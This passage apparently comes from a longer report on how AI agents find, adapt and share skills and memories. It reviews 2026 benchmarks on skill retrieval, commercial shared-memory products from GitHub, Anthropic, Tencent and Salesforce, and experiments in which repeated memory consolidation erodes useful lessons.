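Agents in SkillsBench had only the few skills that came with each task. An agent that can use public skills can choose from roughly two million, according to a count by Li and colleagues. About 1.77 million of them came from marketplaces and most of the rest directly from GitHub. The team's previous snapshot, in January 2026, contained 37,000.

Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each source, but their count is probably the right order of magnitude. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports 1,640,440 skills in a single registry on 6 June 2026, and only 0.52% of the downloadable ones were exact copies of another. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found an overlap of just 6.3% between four marketplaces, though only for software engineering skills.

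### What changes as the library grows

The first problem is space, since the descriptions of 34,000 skills, at 50 tokens each, would take up 1.7 million tokens of context. In *Group of Skills*, Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 an entire library of 2,000 skills at once. On ALFWorld's household tasks, success rose from 83.6% to 92.5%, but the model read about 3 million tokens per task instead of 18,500. Giving it only the closest matches from a similarity search produced the same success rate with 38,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the full library lowered success from 52.8% to 44.9%.

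Near-duplicates are also more common than exact copies. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) started with 22,795 public listings and removed 1,547 whose text matched another's apart from headers, capitals and punctuation. It removed 867 more that had the same name and description as another listing, then about 650 others after an audit of part of the collection for skills that did the same job in different words. If a search returns five skills and four are versions of the same one, the agent has only two distinct skills to choose from.

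The library may also lack the needed skill. A search ranks whatever is in the library, so it returns the closest match even when nothing fits, unless the harness sets a minimum similarity.

### From supplied skills to skills the agent has to find

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, a study from April 2026, measured how much these problems reduce the benefit of skills. It used 84 SkillsBench tasks and 34,198 public skills, with progressively harder conditions. Each model attempted every task three times per condition.

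| Condition | Opus 4.6 | Gain over no skills, in points | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right skills supplied, agent told to open them all | 55.4% | +20.0 | 41.2% |
| Right skills supplied, agent decides which to open | 51.2% | +15.8 | 31.6% |
| Right skills mixed with similar ones, five in total | 43.5% | +8.1 | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the right skills | 40.1% | +4.7 | 26.7% |
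| Agent searches a collection without them | 38.4% | +3.0 | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | | 20.5% |

Opus lost 17 of its 20 points between the first condition and the fifth, including 12 before it had to search for anything. In the third condition, the right skills were in a list of only five, but Opus opened all the right ones in just 31% of runs, down from 49% when the list contained no others. Li and colleagues had concluded from their own runs that discovery is usually not the bottleneck, but their agents had no competing skills to choose from, and opening any of the supplied skills counted as successful discovery.

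Opening a skill doesn't ensure that it helps. With the right skills supplied, a third model, Kimi K2.5, opened at least one in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Opus. Telling Kimi to open them all barely changed its success rate, which went from 38.9% to 38.5% of runs.

When the right skills were missing from the collection, Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills. The study's explanation is that irrelevant skills misled the weaker models. That may be right, but the drops were two points for Kimi and less than one for Qwen, which could easily be chance on 84 tasks. Opus's gain fell from 20 points to 3. The remaining three points could easily be chance too, but the fall is too large to dismiss as chance.

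Poor searching explains only part of that fall. According to the study, SkillsBench's skills nearly spell out the solutions to their own tasks. For a task on counting flood days at American river stations, three skills supply the interface for downloading water levels, the address of the official flood thresholds, and code for the count. Public collections seldom contain advice that fits so exactly, and even a perfect search of the collection in the fifth condition would not have found any.

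### Rewriting the skills before using them

The study also tested whether an agent could adapt the skills it retrieved. The agent read the task and the skills, attempted a solution, judged which skills had helped, and wrote a new set for that one task. It could not see the tests that determined success. A fresh attempt then used the new skills.

Rewriting raised Opus's success rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection contained the right skills, closing most of the gap to the 51.2% it achieved with those skills supplied. When the collection lacked them, the rate barely changed (38.4% before and 37.9% after). According to the study, rewriting makes relevant skills more useful but can't replace missing ones. Kimi's success rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the right skills in the collection, perhaps because it failed to identify the useful ones.

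The study then turned to Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose creators did not design it with skills in mind.

| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 57.7% | 46.6% | 44.7% |
| Retrieved skills | 61.4% | 50.6% | 44.2% |
| Retrieved and rewritten skills | 65.5% | 56.2% | 49.1% |

One of these tasks was to divide a neural network's calculations among several processors. The agent had retrieved two partly relevant skills but opened only one, and its program failed when there was more than one processor. With a rewritten skill that combined the useful parts of both, its program passed every test. Rewriting also raised the share of runs in which Opus opened at least one skill from 41% to 75%.

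However, rewriting gives the agent a practice attempt at the task, and the study has no condition with a practice attempt but no skills. Some of the four points that rewriting added for Opus may therefore come from the practice. But the same practice did not raise Opus's score on SkillsBench when the right skills were missing.

Retrieval helped less in other tests on Terminal-Bench. Kang and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, on 80 of the tasks. It solved 65.5% without skills and 65.8% with up to three retrieved ones, though the cost per attempt fell from 86 to 78 cents. Zeng and colleagues found that retrieving skills by similarity search lowered GPT-5.4's success from 52.8% to 48.3% when the library mostly covered other kinds of work. Without skills, Opus scored about eight points higher in Kang's test than in the April study, so differences in setup can matter as much as the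 April study's whole rise from 57.7% to 65.5%.

### How often search finds the right skill

In the April study, a single similarity search on the task description returned 47% of the right skills in its top five results. When Opus wrote its own queries, read the candidates and searched again, this rose to 65.5%. With only keyword search, Opus found 27%.

SkillRet tests search on a larger scale. Kang and colleagues split its 16,129 skills into 10,123 for training search programs and 6,006 for testing them. They had Opus 4.6 write 4,392 requests, each of which needs one, two or three of the test skills but doesn't name them. The table shows how often a search put the right skills among its top ten results.

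| Search method | Share of right skills found | Requests with every right skill found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 59.4% | 44.6% |
| Best general-purpose embedding model | 76.2% | 61.6% |
| Best embedding model trained on SkillRet | 93.3% | 88.1% |

Requests that need several skills are much harder. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small general-purpose model, found the right skill for 83.8% of requests that needed one, both skills for 25.8% of those that needed two, and all three for 1.8% of those that needed three. If it had an independent 83.8% chance of finding each skill, it would have found all three 59% of the time. It probably falls short because the model turns the whole request into one list of numbers, which can be close to one of the skills and far from the others. A version of the same model trained on SkillRet found all three skills for 42.1% of the requests that needed three.

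Training helps because only a few sentences in a long request indicate which skill it needs. The test requests have a median length of 170 words, and much of the text is background. When Kang and colleagues hid the most informative sentence, the trained program lost nearly all of its advantage over the untrained one.

Near-duplicate skills explain few of the errors on SkillRet. Ranking scores rose by only about three points when any skill that did the same job as the labeled one counted as correct. But SkillRet doesn't test requests that no skill fits, because Opus wrote every request around skills in the collection. Real requests are also often shorter and vaguer than these.

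### Retrieving skills that work together

Group of Skills is meant to show an agent which skill to start with and how the others fit in, which a list of relevant skills doesn't do. Before any task arrives, the system links each skill to at most two others that support it, such as a program that prepares the data or one that checks the output format. For a new task, it picks the best group, adds up to two more groups, and selects a few skills from them. The agent receives these under four fixed headings for where to start, what supports that, what to check and what to avoid. The system also looks for explicit requirements, such as a file format, that the chosen skills don't cover, and either adds a skill for them or lists them as uncovered.

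| What GPT-5.4 received | SkillsBench | ALFWorld | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 25.3% | 83.6% | 52.8% |
| Closest matches by similarity | 34.0% | 92.5% | 48.3% |
| Skills linked by dependency (Graph of Skills) | 35.7% | 91.8% | 46.1% |
| Group of Skills | 39.4% | 95.5% | 60.7% |

Group of Skills had the best average score for all six models on all three benchmarks, but it is less clear that the grouping is responsible. When Zeng and colleagues presented the Graph of Skills selection under the same four headings, its SkillsBench score rose from 35.7% to 37.2%. Group of Skills still scored 2.2 points higher, which could be due to choosing skills in groups, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 3.9 points to a gain of 8.8.

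GPT-5.4 scored only 28.9% with the skills that SkillsBench supplies for each task, lower than its score with skills found by a plain similarity search. This is hard to reconcile with the April study, in which the supplied skills were far better than any the agents retrieved.

Increasing the library size alone barely changed Group of Skills' score on SkillsBench, which was 39.9% with 1,000 skills and 39.4% with 2,000. Even 2,000 skills is a small library compared with the public collections.

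### Why the same skill helps one model and not another

Even the right skill can fail if the model can't use it. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia et al., 2026) describes a skill for making slides that recommends PptxGenJS, a code library. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill. Devstral Small, a weaker model, treated the library as a command-line program and kept issuing commands that didn't work. Without the skill, it used a different library and scored 95.

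Chen and colleagues tested eight models and found that skills lowered the score on 15% of tasks overall, with rates from 7% for Opus 4.6 to 25% for Qwen3-30B. On 87% of tasks, at least one of the eight models gained nothing from the skill. This figure could be high even if skills usually helped each model. If each model failed to benefit on 22% of tasks, independently of the others, at least one of the eight would fail to benefit on 86% of tasks. The 15% figure is a better measure of how often a skill does harm.

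In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, which cites the 87% figure, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording alone matters by writing the same advice for ALFWorld at three levels of detail. The shortest version of one skill is an instruction to search every surface and container once before going back to any of them, while the longest gives six steps and an example. Of four Qwen3 models, the smallest did best with the middle version and the two largest with the longest. Qwen3-8B did best with no skill, solving 32.1% of tasks compared with 25.0% with the middle version. Without skills, it often took a short route to the goal, and the skills led it to explore and deliberate more than it needed to. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they don't follow a simple rule such as "small models need short instructions".

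Yu and colleagues then had a stronger model study each Qwen model's failures and rewrite the skills for that model, keeping a revision of the general skills only if the scores improved. Qwen3-8B's score rose to 57.9%, and the largest model's rose from 41.4% with the original skills to 65.7%. The rewriting drew on hundreds or thousands of practice runs, so the new skills contain lessons from experience as well as better wording.

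The rewritten skills sometimes contained opposite instructions. In an online shopping test, Qwen3-4B tended to guess when a product's colour was only similar to the one requested, so its instruction was to match the colour exactly or leave. Qwen3-8B gave up on products too easily, so its instruction was to buy an approximate match for partial credit. Swapping the two instructions would probably make each model's habit worse.

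### Identical copies and new models

Instances with the same weights avoid most of this mismatch. If a skill helps one instance over repeated runs, it should help the others on similar tasks, so testing it takes far less work than it would for a group of different people. A misleading skill will also tend to mislead all of them in the same way.

The instances need the same harness and software as well as the same weights. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash used the same skill on a scheduling task in two harnesses and scored 100 in a minimal one and 0 in OpenCode. OpenCode's longer instructions led the model to make a formatting error that made the output unreadable. Overall, changing the harness affected scores about as much as changing the model. When a software library that a skill relied on was missing, two Qwen models succeeded in only 33% to 67% of runs. Opus 4.6 still succeeded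 every time, but it wrote over 50% more text while diagnosing the problem and installing the library.

Upgrading the model changes the weights of every instance, so skills that suited the old model may not suit the new one. In SkillsBench's OpenHands runs, Opus 4.8 scored 3.6 points higher than Opus 4.7 without skills but only 1.0 point higher with them. A difference that small may be due to chance, but a company that tested the two models without its skills could easily expect too much from the upgrade.

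Adapting skills to each new model can help. SkVM measures a model's basic abilities in a given harness and rewrites each skill to suit them, for example by giving full file paths to a model that can't work out partial ones. With this rewriting, skills hurt performance on 4.5% of tasks, down from 15%.

A company can also retest its own library for each new model. Testing 100 skills on five tasks each, with three runs per task using the skill and three without it, takes 3,000 runs. At the 86 cents per attempt that Kang and colleagues paid without skills, that costs about $2,600. The same test for two million public skills would take 60 million runs and cost more than $50 million, so an agent that downloads a public skill will usually get one that nobody has tested with its model.

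## Organization-wide memory and skills in commercial products

A company that doesn't want to rely on untested public skills can collect its own. Several vendors now sell products that distribute these skills to a company's agents, along with facts that the agents pick up as they work. Vendors and their customers have to decide who may write entries that other people's agents will follow, because a wrong or confidential entry may reach hundreds of colleagues. Most of the experiments described so far could ignore this question.

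### Who may write at each level

Products usually sort knowledge by how many people it concerns. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, separates a user's preferences from facts about a code repository, according to GitHub's guide to Copilot Memory. Administrators can also write default instructions for every repository in their organization. This feature left its test phase in April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot organization custom instructions are generally available* (2026). The table adds two products described below, from Anthropic and the Chinese company Tencent.

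| Level | Who writes | Whose agents read it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The user's own agents | That user's | A preferred style for describing changes, in Copilot |
| Project | Agents working for people who may change the code | Those of everyone with access to the project and the memory feature | A build command, in Copilot |
| Team | The entry's owner, who must choose to share it | The team's | A reviewed skill, in Tencent's Team Memory |
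| Company | Administrators or developers | All that the company connects | Default instructions in Copilot, or a read-only store in Claude Managed Agents |

Agents can freely write memories that few people will read, but people control what is shared more widely. This protects the company from agents' mistakes but also slows the spread of what agents learn. A Copilot agent can save a fact for its own repository within seconds. To share that fact with the whole organization, an administrator has to hear of it and decide to add it to the default instructions.

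Moving an entry up a level is mostly manual work. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, recommends four steps for notes that an agent has kept on a developer's own machine: checking the note against the code, moving it into the project's documentation or instruction file, having the change reviewed as usual, and deleting the original so that the two copies can't conflict. In the billing program, a developer would first have to notice the lesson about odd cents. Confirming it in `legacy/`, adding a line to AGENTS.md and getting a colleague to approve it might then take only ten minutes.

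Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, automates one such step. When a difficult customer-service case needs several experts, they work on it in a shared channel with an AI agent called Slackbot. Slackbot turns the conversation into a knowledge article when the case closes, and looks for similar cases and relevant articles when the next one opens. This addresses the problem that nobody has a reason to reopen a finished handoff note.

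### How Copilot saves and checks a fact

GitHub (2026) opened Copilot's memory to all paying customers on 15 January as a public preview. At first, three kinds of agent used it, all reading and writing the same entries. The coding agent completes tasks on its own, the command-line agent works with a developer, and the code review agent comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's developers accept or reject.

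In GitHub's example of the design, the review agent looks at a pull request in which an experienced developer changed a version number in three files. It infers that the three numbers belong together and calls a tool that saves the following entry.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | API version synchronization |
| Fact | The version must be the same in the client, the server and the documentation |
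| Citations | `constants.ts`, line 12; `api.go`, line 8; `api-reference.md`, line 37 |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection between client and server or cause subtle bugs |

When another agent starts a session in the same repository, the harness puts the most recent entries into that agent's context. GitHub's first version had no search. The harness also instructs the agent to open the cited lines before applying an entry.

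If this agent has to raise the version number on the server, it reads the entry, finds the number in all three places and changes each one. It then saves the entry again, which renews the entry's date. If someone has since moved the documentation, the third citation no longer points to it, and the harness prompts the agent to save a corrected entry with the new location. Copilot deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

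GitHub considered using a separate background program to merge duplicate entries in the store and remove outdated ones. It decided that this would cost too much at its scale and would still leave work for the agent reading the entries. One reason is that a project usually has several branches, which are parallel versions that different people are working on. A logging rule may hold in one branch and not in another, so no single verdict on the entry would be right for every branch. An agent that checks the code in its own branch gets the right answer for that branch, and the check takes only a few file reads.

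The check works less well for rules than for descriptions. Suppose a rule requires the client and server versions to match, but the client is at 2.2.0 and the server at 2.1.4. Either the rule no longer applies or someone has broken it, and the agent can't tell which from the cited lines alone. If it guesses wrongly, it may "correct" the memory entry when it should have flagged the mismatch in the code.

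An agent can verify a memory entry only as far as the code supports it, but the earlier experiments with memory files suggest that agents benefit most from facts the code doesn't show. For example, nothing in the billing program shows that customer 4417 writes the month first or that another team owns `legacy/`. The version-number example falls in between, because each number is visible in the code but the connection between them is easy to miss.

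The 28-day limit also removes correct entries that agents rarely need. An agent that learns in January how the billing program closes the year's accounts will find the entry gone the following January, unless other work has kept it in use.

### GitHub's tests

GitHub worried most about false entries, so it seeded repositories with entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant lines or nonexistent locations. GitHub reports that in every case the agents checked the citations, noticed the contradiction and replaced the entry with a correct one, but it did not publish the number of cases. A citation to a nonexistent line is also about the easiest error to catch. A harder test would use plausible misreadings of the right line, which agents are more likely to produce on their own.

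In a second test, agents filled the store while working through old tasks, and GitHub then had the review agent examine later pull requests. GitHub deliberately included many entries from branches that developers had abandoned. Memory still raised the review agent's precision (the share of its comments that were right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it found) by 4%.

The third test was an A/B test on customers, in which some of the work ran with memory and some without.

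| Agent and measure | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, pull requests merged | 83% | 90% |
| Review agent, positive feedback on comments | 75% | 77% |

GitHub reports a less than 1 in 100,000 probability of seeing either difference by chance. It doesn't give the group sizes, but reaching that level would take very roughly 900 pull requests and 18,000 rated comments in each group, if the groups were equal and the results independent. If GitHub instead assigned whole repositories or users to a group, results from the same repository or user would resemble one another, and the evidence would be weaker than it appears.

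A seven-point increase is large for a system that already succeeded 83% of the time. Without memory, 17 of every 100 pull requests went unmerged, so even if memory never caused a failure, it must have turned at least 7 of those 17 into merges, a gain (G) of 41%. If memory also turned 2% of the successes into failures (a regression, R, of 2%), the gain would have to be 51%. The gains from the memory files in the ETH Zurich study were far smaller.

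Part of the gap may come from how success was measured, because the ETH study's tests did not check the conventions that Copilot's agents save and that developers consider before merging. A merge is weaker evidence than a passing test that the code is correct, since a developer can merge a bug without noticing it.

GitHub tested its own product and published the results in a post promoting it. It compared memory with no memory, so colleagues' sessions could account for only a small part of the benefit. It also didn't report how many of the repositories already had a good instruction file, which might have provided some of the same facts without memory.

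### What has changed since January

Memory was optional at first, but GitHub turned it on by default for individual subscribers in March. In *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), GitHub also promised that the checks keep Copilot from ever using stale or inaccurate information, but the planted entries don't support a claim that strong.

GitHub added user preferences to Copilot Memory in May. They apply to one person across repositories and don't affect anyone else, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026). A preference can't be backed by a code citation, so Copilot may store a quotation from the user instead, and the agent judges whether the preference still applies. The review agent ignores user preferences, which seems sensible, since a reviewer should hold everyone's code to the same standard.

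Most of the other changes give people more control. Since late May, the permission request for saving an entry shows whether only the user or every contributor will see it (GitHub, *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*, 2026). Administrators can also turn the feature off for a repository, which stops agents from reading existing facts but doesn't delete them. In June, GitHub extended user preferences to business customers and let their administrators export or delete these preferences in bulk (GitHub, *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise*, 2026).

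Agents can now upvote an entry they confirm instead of saving a duplicate, or downvote one they find outdated and save a replacement. When a user asks Copilot to forget something, that also only downvotes the entry. To remove it permanently, the user has to delete it in GitHub's settings.

The memory feature became available in the JetBrains code editors in August. Digital Magazin's *Copilot JetBrains* advises teams to separate lasting knowledge, such as the command for running the tests, from temporary details, such as a recent emergency workaround, which probably isn't worth keeping. The feature is still a preview, and a fact about a repository is still available only to agents working in that repository.

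### File stores in Claude Managed Agents

Anthropic took a different approach in April 2026 with memory for Claude Managed Agents, its service for running long tasks on its own servers. Each memory store is a set of ordinary files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that Claude reads and edits them with the same commands it uses for any other file, and that several agents can work in one store at once without overwriting each other.

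The developer decides which agents may open a store and whether they may write to it. In Anthropic's example, agents can read but not change an organization-wide store, and can read and change the store of the user they work for. Suppose a company keeps its refund policy in the shared store, and a support agent discovers that the stated deadline is wrong for customers in one country. The agent can record this in its user's store, but agents working for other users will keep quoting the wrong deadline until a developer corrects the policy.

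Giving agent instances write access to shared memory, rather than read access alone, would let one mistaken or manipulated instance change a policy for everyone. A company has to choose between learning quickly and limiting the damage from a bad lesson, and it may reasonably choose differently for a refund policy than for tips on reading scanned forms.

Anthropic provides an audit log for dealing with errors that get into memory. It records which agent and session made each change. Developers can return to an earlier version or remove text from the history, for instance if an agent saved a customer's password. Techzine, a trade publication, notes that developers can also export the files and manage them outside the running agents.

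These tools help a company after someone has noticed a problem, whereas Copilot's citations are meant to catch it before an agent acts. Rolling back a store doesn't retract the wrong answers agents already sent. But Anthropic's approach covers facts that aren't based on code, which make up most of the knowledge in customer service or document processing. In those fields, a record of who wrote what and when may be the best check available.

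In Anthropic's announcement, Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, credits the memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% less waiting time. This is a customer's statement on a vendor's product page, with no published study design. It doesn't define a first-pass error, give the number of tasks, or specify whether anything else changed between the two measurements. If 97 of an agent's 100 errors were the same mistake, a single note that prevented it would cut errors by 97%. That would be useful to Rakuten but weak evidence of what memory does for other work. Wisedocs, a document-processing company, similarly reports 30% faster verification after its agents began to remember common document problems.

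### Tencent's Team Memory

Tencent released a test version of Team Memory in August 2026 as part of an open-source project. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes a hub that holds four kinds of material.

| Kind | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Chat Memory | Preferences, decisions and facts from conversations, condensed in four stages into a lasting picture of the user |
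| Skill | Procedures from completed work, with versions and a review before sharing |
| LLM-Wiki | Documents and specifications rewritten as linked pages |
| Code-Graph | An index of a program's parts and how they call each other |

Each agent gets only what its role requires. A market research agent might receive competitor analyses, while a coding agent receives the code index. New material is private until its owner shares it with the team, particular people or roles, or a single agent.

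According to Kerner, Tencent's documentation covers owners, versions and the status of each item, but describes no way to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already reused, or to decide between two agents that have recorded opposite things. If one teammate's agent writes that the odd cent belongs on the first instalment and another's writes that it belongs on the last, the next agent can see how each entry developed but has to pick one itself, whereas Copilot's agents would at least have to look at the code.

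Developers raised this within hours of the launch. Austin Green argued that errors spread faster in a shared memory because they reach people who never saw the session that produced them. In a June VentureBeat survey, 57% of companies surveyed had traced an agent's confidently wrong answer to missing or inconsistent context. Sharing memory helps with missing context but can make inconsistency worse.

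Tencent tested whether an agent still applies what it knows about a user after long use. It reports that accuracy rose from 48% to 76% when the agent had a condensed profile of the user. The test covers memory about one person, so it doesn't measure what teammates gain from each other's agents.

### Salesforce's collective memory

Salesforce's Data 360 platform gathers a company's existing data and live signals such as delivery delays. In December 2025, ITdaily's *Salesforce and Informatica introduce shared memory for AI agents* described the platform as a shared memory. All agents that query it see the same records, but none of those records comes from an agent's own experience.

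A year later, on 3 December 2026, the company announced Agent Memory, which captures new information from conversations between agents, employees and customers. In *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*, Dotson (2026) gives the example of a customer who mentions plans to expand into Europe when talking to a sales agent. A marketing agent could then use this information to plan a campaign.

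Unlike Copilot's memory, this carries what an agent learned in one department to agents in another. In this example, though, it carries news about a customer rather than a better way of doing the work. News is easier to share, since the marketing agent can use it without knowing how the sales agent obtained it. It is also more likely to be confidential, and the customer may have told its supplier about Europe without intending the supplier to use that information for advertising.

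On the same day, Salesforce announced a second product, Agent Identity, which gives an agent its own permissions instead of all the permissions of the person it works for. An agent might be allowed to read account details and draft an email, but a person would have to send it. Such rules limit what the agent can open and do, but they can't as easily cover whether a remark in one conversation was meant for use in another, which a tactful employee would judge from the situation.

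### Skills and instructions that companies publish

Besides memory that agents write, a company can give all its agents the same skills, many of which now come from software vendors. In August 2026, Salesforce (2026) and Anthropic released a plugin for Claude with 37 sales skills for tasks such as updating the list of expected deals. In December, OpenAI released an expanded Salesforce plugin for ChatGPT, still in beta, with sales skills and workflows for marketing and pricing. Employees can also assign such work to "dots", OpenAI's agents that continue a task between conversations and can take assignments in a shared Slack channel.

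Administrators of ChatGPT's business plans enable the Salesforce plugin and decide whether agents may change records or only read them, according to etailment's *Salesforce-Daten in ChatGPT*. Salesforce's existing permissions still apply, and users have to confirm the changes an agent proposes.

A vendor's skill reaches far more widely than anything else in this section. Salesforce can write a procedure once and distribute it to agents at thousands of companies. But the procedure describes how to use Salesforce, which is the same everywhere, and contains nothing that one customer's agents learned about their own work. Copilot's memory does store what agents learn while working in a repository, but it doesn't share that knowledge with other repositories.

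Copilot applies an administrator's default instructions in every repository, so they suit rules that most projects need. A warning that few projects need, such as one about the accounting export, belongs in a skill instead.

### Why knowledge doesn't reach every copy of a model

None of these products divides its memory by model. Two instances of GPT-6 Astra, one in Copilot and one in ChatGPT, presumably have the same weights, but only Copilot's agents can read Copilot's repository facts. Within Copilot, instances of different companies' models can read the same facts. These boundaries follow accounts and contracts, so a theory of identical digital minds would not predict them.

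Access rights are the first of these boundaries. Copilot creates a repository fact only when the person directing the agent has permission to change the code, and uses it only for people with access to the same repository. Companies can also mark sensitive files that Copilot must not use as context. This rule has covered the Copilot app and command-line agent since September, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). If a company excludes `legacy/`, those agents can't read the code that explains why the export rejects an invoice, and each may have to discover the problem by trial and error.

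Copilot assigns each of a developer's preferences to the company whose licence is active at the time. If a freelancer has one licence from a bank and another from a retailer, what Copilot learns about her habits at the bank is unavailable when she works for the retailer. According to GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise*, Copilot uses no memory for a developer with subscriptions from several organizations unless all of them have enabled it. The feature is off for companies until an administrator turns it on.

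*Memory*, a feature of the database company ClickHouse's assistant, is more restrictive still. Each entry belongs to one user, and no other user's agents have access to it. Cloudflare lets developers set up separate memories for users, agents, teams or customer companies.

Customers want much of this. A bank would not buy an assistant that passed its methods on to competitors, and in the ShareMem experiments, agents did worse when they saw other users' preferences. But if the company's web shop has its own repository and sends invoices to the same accounting export, its agents can repeat the odd-cent mistake because they are not allowed to open the store that contains the answer.

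Training could in principle carry lessons across these boundaries, because a new model's weights go to everyone who uses it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained models on the prompts, code and feedback of individual Copilot users who don't opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub exempts business customers, so this training doesn't pass on lessons from a company's agents. It may share the individuals' data with Microsoft but not with outside model providers, so those providers' models aren't trained on it, even when they run in Copilot.

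Even when a company wants to share lessons among all its agents, its software may make this difficult. VS Code alone offers three kinds of memory: Copilot's cloud store, an experimental file inside the repository, and an older set of local notes that Microsoft will retire in February 2027. The repository file doesn't reuse the local notes, and commands that delete the notes don't affect the cloud store. The company's memory policies on GitHub don't apply to the repository file, and an agent may accidentally publish the file with a code change.

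Text is easy to copy between such stores, but the rules about who may read it are harder to copy because each product has its own list of users and permissions. In a release reproduced in BIIA's *Salesforce partners with Databricks to help AI agents*, Salesforce and the data company Databricks complain that customers have to recreate these rules for every system, which leaves gaps. They were announcing a product to fix this, so they had reason to stress it, but the problem is familiar to anyone who has moved a shared folder between two companies' services. Bostrom's condition that copies need a standardized format is therefore only partly met. Plain text provides a format for the lessons, but there is still no format for the attached permissions that all these products accept.

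## What is lost when agents rewrite their lessons

A store that keeps every trajectory in full soon becomes too long to read. In the experiments in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 400 small puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, and 1,200 took up 733,000. A single large software task can produce as much text as the 400 puzzles.

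Many memory systems therefore use *consolidation*, in which a model rewrites many trajectories or entries into fewer, more general lessons. Unlike the summary in a handoff note, a consolidated lesson draws on several tasks and is meant for new ones. Consolidation keeps the store short, but the model must decide again what to leave out at each update.

### One cycle, and a lesson that loses its condition

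Suppose agents working on the billing program have finished a few tasks since the last update. The model groups the new trajectories with the entries they resemble. It then abstracts each group, writing down what its members have in common and leaving out details such as customers and amounts. It merges the result with the existing entry on the subject, overwriting the old text. The harness then deletes the trajectories to save space.

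Here is what three such cycles could do to the lesson about the accounting export.

| Rewrite | New task in the group | The lesson afterwards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Instalments | If an invoice goes to the accounting export, put the odd cent on the last instalment. The export rejects anything else. | |
| First | A yearly subscription in monthly parts | When a customer pays an invoice in parts, put the odd cent on the last part, or the invoice may fail. | The export |
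| Second | A discount shared among the lines of an invoice | When you divide an amount, put the odd cent on the last part. | Payments, and the reason |
| Third | Postage shared between two parcels | Always put rounding differences last. | Every condition |

The next instance has to split a payment between two cards, where the odd cent belongs on the first card. It reads the third version and charges the cent to the second card. Each rewrite looked reasonable because the new wording was true of every task in the group, but none of those tasks showed where the rule stops applying. The first trajectory was deleted, so the instance can't look up the reason for the rule.

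Small losses add up quickly. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of preserving a condition attached to a lesson, the condition has about a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and an 8% chance of surviving fifty.

### Nineteen puzzles the model could already solve

Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested consolidation under conditions that should have favoured it. They used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid into the second, and writes a program that applies it. The puzzles came from six families, including one whose rule concerns only the objects inside a frame and another whose rule concerns only the largest object.

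The researchers chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They showed it the puzzles one at a time with the correct solutions, and it updated its memory after each. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19 (52.6%) with the memory in its context. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the detailed results give roughly that figure as the accuracy.) When the model instead consolidated all 19 solutions in a single update, it solved 18.

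After 190 updates in one such run, the memory held a single entry, which described how to find a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. GPT-5.4 then tried a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Without the memory, it wrote a program of a few lines that passed all ten tests, but with the memory it looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and failed all ten.

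However, the fall from 100% overstates the damage. Results vary between runs, so choosing puzzles that the model has just solved makes the starting score too high. Over ten repeats, accuracy averaged 55.8% after one-by-one updates and 70.0% after a single update. The single update may also have done some harm, but the 14-point gap between the two schedules is the more reliable result.

A larger test avoids most of this problem. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of its attempts without memory, and ran each condition ten times.

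| Memory | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The change in the average after the first round could be chance, but the loss of 11 puzzles is too large for that, since a model with an even chance of solving a puzzle would fail it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand cases. For the average to stay at 55.1%, the model must have solved the other 22 puzzles about 83% of the time. The memory seems to have made two thirds of the puzzles easier and the rest nearly impossible. After ten rounds, success on the puzzles the model could still solve had fallen to about 64%, so most of the gain had been lost too.

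### Agents that manage their own memory

Those tests made the model follow a fixed procedure, but a more capable agent might know when to leave its notes alone. To check this, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four models control of their memory in OpenCode, a general coding harness, with reasoning set to maximum. The agents could inspect, revise and delete entries as they liked. The scores are for 50 puzzles.

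| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models did best early, after 32 to 128 steps, and then got worse. Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its no-memory level, which contradicts the paper's caption that every model fell to that level or below. GPT-5.5 solved one more puzzle at its best than it had at the start, and five fewer by the end.

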